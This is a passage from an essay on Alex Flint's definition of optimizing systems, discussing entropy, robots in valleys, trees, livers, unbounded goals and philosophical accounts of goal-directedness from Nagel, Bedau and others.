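Flint saw part of this problem. He noted that any of his systems, sealed in a chamber for long enough, would run out of power, decay and end up as a uniform gas, so in one sense there are no optimizing systems. He didn't think this very serious, since people say that a thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature without adding that both will eventually fall apart. But he suggested that the definition could be refined, either by asking only whether the system tends towards its target set within a time limit or by assuming an outside source of power.

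A time limit solves the problem of eventual decay, because the builders finish the house long before their chamber turns into gas. But reversibility is still a problem, because the volume of microstates stays the same over any length of time.

Outside power comes closer but isn't enough by itself. If energy flows into a box and nothing flows out, the box heats up and its entropy rises. Another commenter therefore amended Flint's wording to require both a low-entropy power source and an entropy sink, somewhere for the disorder to go. A system that optimizes by X bits would then have to send at least X bits of entropy into the sink. The commenter was unsure how to define the source and the sink rigorously, and the mushroom example shows why this is tricky. Letting heat out through the walls would remove most of the entropy, but the carbon dioxide and water left in the box would still have more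 possible arrangements than the sugar and oxygen they came from, so the sink has to take the waste gases too.

The sink usually receives far more bits than it must absorb. The toy house requires it to absorb 72 bits, while a person at rest gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, which at room temperature carries about 3 × 10^22 bits every second. The amendment is therefore a condition that a system has to meet, and is almost no help in measuring how well the system optimizes.

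#### Three ways to pay

In December 2025, Daniel C, who works with the physicist Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, restated the question in terms of parts of the world. An agent can never reduce the world's total entropy, but it can reduce the entropy of one part, and Daniel C lists three ways to do so.

The agent can release waste heat into its surroundings, as the builders and the cooled trapdoor do. It can also move the disorder into its own memory, like the demon that keeps a record of every molecule.

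The remaining way is to use information that the agent already has. Suppose a molecule is in one of 1,024 compartments, and a notebook already contains the compartment's number. The molecule and the notebook each have 10 bits of entropy, but because they match, the pair also has only 10 bits in total. A machine that reads the notebook can move the molecule to compartment 1. The molecule then has 0 bits and the notebook still has 10, so the total is unchanged and no entropy has to go anywhere else. But the notebook no longer matches the molecule's position, so erasing it for reuse would mean moving the usual 10 bits of entropy elsewhere.

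Looking at parts in this way preserves most of Flint's verdicts. An analyst still has to describe the whole system to work out what it will do, but should compare the sizes of the two sets only for the part in question, such as the wall panels on the building site, the position and speed of the ball, or the estimate in the computer's memory. The rest of the system, and whatever lies outside it, can take up the entropy. However, the metal bar then passes too, because its temperature pattern is as valid a choice of part as the position of a ball. This approach also replaces the "physically closed system" of Flint's opening summary with the wording in his introduction, where only "some part of the universe" has to move towards the target set.

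## Which part does the optimizing? Robots, trees and livers

In Flint's sealed chamber, the builders seem to do the optimizing, and the timber seems to be what they work on. A ball rolling down a valley has no such division. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint adds a robot to the valley and asks what changes.

### A robot in the valley

The robot's goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Flint keeps the same basin and target set, though the basin should now also require a working robot. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball on its own, but the robot lifts the ball over it, so the system can withstand more kinds of disturbance. Flint imagines a series of systems, from the bare valley to one with an increasingly capable robot, and concludes that optimization comes in degrees.

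The robot also brings new weaknesses. One flipped bit in its code can disable it, whereas almost no microscopic change to a ball and a valley will keep the ball from reaching the bottom. A broken robot matters only when there is a barrier in the ball's way, because otherwise the ball rolls down without help.

Another flipped bit could do more harm. Suppose the robot scores each possible move by multiplying the ball's resulting height by −1, then makes the move with the highest score. Computers usually store the sign of such a number in a single bit. If that bit flips, the multiplier becomes +1 and the robot starts taking the ball uphill.

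This is retargeting, because a microscopic change has given the system a new target set. But in his conclusion Flint also asks that the new system be equally robust, and this one isn't, because gravity now works against the robot. His example of a robot moving a vase meets this stricter condition. If someone changes the few memory cells that hold the destination, the robot will take the vase to the new place just as reliably.

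The vase also illustrates duality. The robot fetches the vase if someone moves it across the room, but the vase stays where it is if someone cuts a wire in the robot. One reader suggested measuring duality by how well a part's present state predicts its own next state, given the state of everything around it. The robot and a rock on the floor would both score highly, because the measure picks out things that are separate from their surroundings, whether or not they optimize anything.

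Robustness is hard to reduce to a single score. The robot can cope with barriers, and the bare valley has no code to corrupt, so each survives a disturbance that the other may not. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, added that a tiny disturbance can stop a very powerful optimizer, as when someone flicks its off switch. He argued that a useful measure of a disturbance's size would require knowing in advance which part does the optimizing. This is a serious problem for Flint, who wanted to avoid having to identify that part first. Listing the disturbances a system survives is still informative.

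### The tree

Flint's tree grows in a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil at the bottom and suitable air above. Almost all arrangements of the cube's atoms are a uniform gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. The target set is the arrangements in which the tree has reached its maximum size, which is limited by how far it can carry sugars up and down its trunk. The basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, even if the tree is still a seed.

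That basin is too broad, because a healthy seedling without enough carbon or light does not belong in it. If the cube held 10 metres of soil and 90 metres of ordinary air, the air would contain about 190 kilograms of carbon, enough for less than 400 kilograms of dry wood. A large tree weighs several tonnes, so the rest of the carbon would have to come from decaying matter in the soil or from air with more carbon dioxide.

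Within the basin, the tree is very robust. If someone moves the soil around, strips off leaves or saws off a branch, the tree will still grow to full size, though perhaps in a different shape. Flint says it would even grow a new trunk if someone cut it down at the base. That is true of willows, hazels and many other broadleaved trees, but most pines would die.

#### Natural selection and DNA

Flint argues that no part of the tree does the optimizing. Natural selection may explain how the seed came to exist, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth, and nobody could point to it inside the cube the way they could point to the robot in the valley.

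DNA is a better candidate because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also needs the cell to make proteins and the whole tree to collect water and energy. Flint compares it to the robot's memory, which does nothing without the rest of the robot.

Flint is right that the tree has little duality between the optimizer and what it optimizes. The whole tree could be said to optimize the soil and air, as the whole robot optimizes the vase, since it turns material from both into wood and leaves. But the target is a state of the tree itself, so a carbon atom that moves from the air into a leaf goes from the part being worked on to the part doing the work. The tree also recovers from a lost branch about as well as from disturbed soil, whereas the robot handles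 disturbances to its task much better than damage to itself.

*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a post from March 2026, offers a term that would suit the DNA: "scaffolded optimizer." The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls genes and viruses "scaffolded reproducers" because they can reproduce only by using machinery that isn't their own. The post extends the idea to agents that depend on outside machinery to achieve their goals, and suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a less committal name for them. A person with a hammer also depends on something external, but can use their hands and brain to find and use many kinds of tools, whereas a virus has to drift until it meets a suitable cell. Calling DNA a scaffolded optimizer would recognize its influence on the tree without implying that it can optimize on its own.

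Flint rates the tree as partly retargetable, because altering its leaf shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. That is true of a grown tree, but all those cells descend from one fertilized egg, so changing a single molecule at that stage could have the same effect.

#### Could a tree be an agent?

Flint uses the tree as an example of an optimizing system that is not a goal-directed agent. A commenter doubted this, pointing out that branches grow towards light and roots towards water, and that a tree drops its leaves as if it had predicted the winter. The commenter suggested that even if no separate part of the tree makes decisions, the tree as a whole might, and connected this with an open question from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant about whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

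Another objection was that a well-built AI system should keep working when a server fails or some of its data is corrupted, and ideally when its own code has minor bugs. Such a system would lack the fragility that Flint associates with the optimizing part of a dualistic system, even though it would plainly be doing the optimizing. Flint agreed that the degree of duality is a poor guide to whether a system contains anything like an AI. He said that most AI systems at the time were dualistic because they ran on dependable computers that the world around them hardly disturbed. Given that concession, the tree's lack of duality can't show that it isn't an agent.

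### The liver and the bank balance

For Filan's liver example, Flint treats a person working to make money, together with the whole economy, as the system. The basin contains the arrangements in which that person is healthy, has a working liver and wants money, and the target set contains those in which the person's bank balance is high. Someone who loses a job can look for another, so Flint counts the person and economy together as an optimizing system.

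Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a fuel pump is what really moves a car. The car needs its pump to move, but it needs many other parts just as much.

Filan replied that the liver is clearly an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body's condition stable. But he had been asking whether it optimizes its owner's *income*, and he said it does not.

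Flint showed that an optimizing system need not have one part that does all the optimizing, but Filan had asked a different question, about a particular organ and a particular quantity. Flint's own method can answer it. If a surgeon removes half of a healthy liver for a transplant, the rest grows back to nearly full size within months, so the liver and the body around it recover from the disturbance. If the liver's owner loses half their savings, they may work longer hours, but the liver does nothing to recover the money.

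In a comment, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah proposed a related test, in which an object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that task. By this test, a liver would solve the task of earning money, because giving one to an ambitious person who is dying of liver failure could get them earning again. Shah noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which forms an optimizing system for correct accounts only when it has a human user. He suggested requiring the system to reach the target whatever the human does. The liver fails this requirement because a person who doesn't want to make money won't do so just because they have a working liver.

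Philosophers of biology distinguish between functions and goals. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Tugby (2024) describes a view in *The property of goal-directedness* on which a part has a function if it contributes to some goal of a larger system. The liver can therefore contribute to its owner's goal of earning money without having that goal itself.

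### Goals without an end state

Flint mentions only in brackets that a bank balance has no upper limit. This leaves the target set unclear, because "high" could mean above $100,000 or above $10 million. Whichever threshold an analyst chooses, the person may keep earning after crossing it, and the target set doesn't explain why.

Ngo gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible. An object with mass can always get closer to the speed of light but can never reach it, so there is no fastest state to serve as the target. He suggested ranking all states and asking whether the system moves up the ranking despite disturbances. Kosoy likewise thought a graded scale suits agents better than a division into good and bad states. Yudkowsky's measure already uses a ranking.

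Flint worried that using a ranking of states would let everything qualify as an optimizing system. Someone could rank the states of a billiard table in the order they happen to occur, and the table would then move up the ranking perfectly. He found the option of allowing only simple rankings "quite dicey". He wanted to keep the idea that an optimizing system returns to its course after a disturbance.

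Ngo's counterexample was a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens there, even after someone moves the rock out of the box. The only ranking that fits ranks all states equally, which Flint agreed should count as zero optimization. Flint's ideal satellite is another counterexample, since it repeats the same states every orbit and so can't keep rising in any ranking. Flint came to think that a definition based on rankings was possible, but it would need a measure of how tightly the system's behaviour is constrained, and he didn't have one that covered Ngo's traveller.

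Dovetail has since defined an optimizing system, on its page *Optimization*, as one that moves up a given ordering of states. The system's strength depends on how far it climbs and how long it takes. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail acknowledges that one could call any outcome the target. It doesn't consider this a serious threat, but says a good definition should clear it up.

A series of thresholds would preserve much of Flint's test. For a bank balance, the analyst could ask whether the person gets above $10,000 and gets back above it after a loss, then repeat the question for $100,000 and higher amounts. Each threshold defines an ordinary target set. If the analyst fixed the made-up ranking for the billiard table in advance, it would fail, because moving one ball would send the table through different states with no tendency to return to the high-ranking ones.

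### From optimizing systems to agents

Ngo also gave the example of a black hole, crediting it to Ramana Kumar. Flint accepted that a black hole is an optimizing system but added that it doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles. He conceded that his definition was therefore not yet a very good definition of agency.

Kosoy proposed in her review of *The ground of optimization* that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. She considered this essential for thinking about AI risk because the same category would otherwise include pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming. These dangers, she argued, need very different solutions. She also objected that Flint described a class of AI systems that optimize without being agents but gave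 only a tree as an example.

Taken literally, Kosoy's description of an agent also fits a ball, which will roll to the bottom of any of a thousand valleys with no information about which one it is in. Learning requires behaviour to change with experience. A robot that finds a gap in a barrier on its first trip and goes straight to it on its second has learned, whereas a ball released again from the same place will hit the barrier again.

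#### Nagel's pendulum

The philosopher Ernest Nagel faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when he tried to define goal-directed processes without assuming a mind. Suppes (1980), in a review of *Teleology Revisited*, lists Nagel's three requirements. The process must be plastic, meaning it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It must be persistent, meaning it compensates for disturbances. The variables that control it must also be independent of one another within their normal range. Nagel's main example was the system that keeps blood at about 90% water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

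A marble in a bowl and a pendulum slowing to rest are both plastic and persistent. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel didn't want to call them goal-directed, because almost anything that settles into equilibrium would then qualify. Nagel added the requirement of independent variables to exclude them. If someone pulls a 1-kilogram pendulum on a 1-metre string 10 centimetres to one side, the force pulling it back is always about 1 newton, because the position fixes the force. A steam engine's governor, by contrast, has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two variables depend on each other only because someone connected them.

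Bedau, also a philosopher, answered with more complicated pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature, so temperature and gravity affect it independently. Another has a steel weight and a magnet underneath, so two independent forces pull it back. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Saying that a governor works only because of how someone connected it doesn't help either, because a bowl also depends on its structure. A marble will no longer return to the centre if someone slices off the sides.

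Bedau concluded that behaviour is goal-directed only if it is of value to something. A marble in a bowl has no goal, but the same marble and bowl could be part of a goal-directed system if they served as a creature's organ of balance. Bedau's criterion explains why a tree seems different from a black hole, since growth can be good for a tree. It also means that two physically identical bowls can be classified differently, which Flint's definition avoids by considering only what a system does.

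Flint doesn't need Nagel's third requirement, because he accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system without saying it has a goal. A separate account of goals may also depend on the observer. Okasha questions the usual assumption that goal-directedness is an objective property that people can reliably recognize. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel's own doubt about whether the distinction always has an objective basis. Nagel noted that before Newton, people regarded even falling objects and rising smoke as goal-directed.

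Agents can also have goals that they never reach. Tugby discusses a cat waiting at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. A robot too weak to lift the ball over a barrier may still be trying to, but the system will fail Flint's test for that barrier. One could test for such goals by giving the robot a stronger arm or releasing a mouse in front of the cat. But Tugby finds that the most obvious ways of building such "what if" tests into a definition either face counterexamples or make the definition empty.
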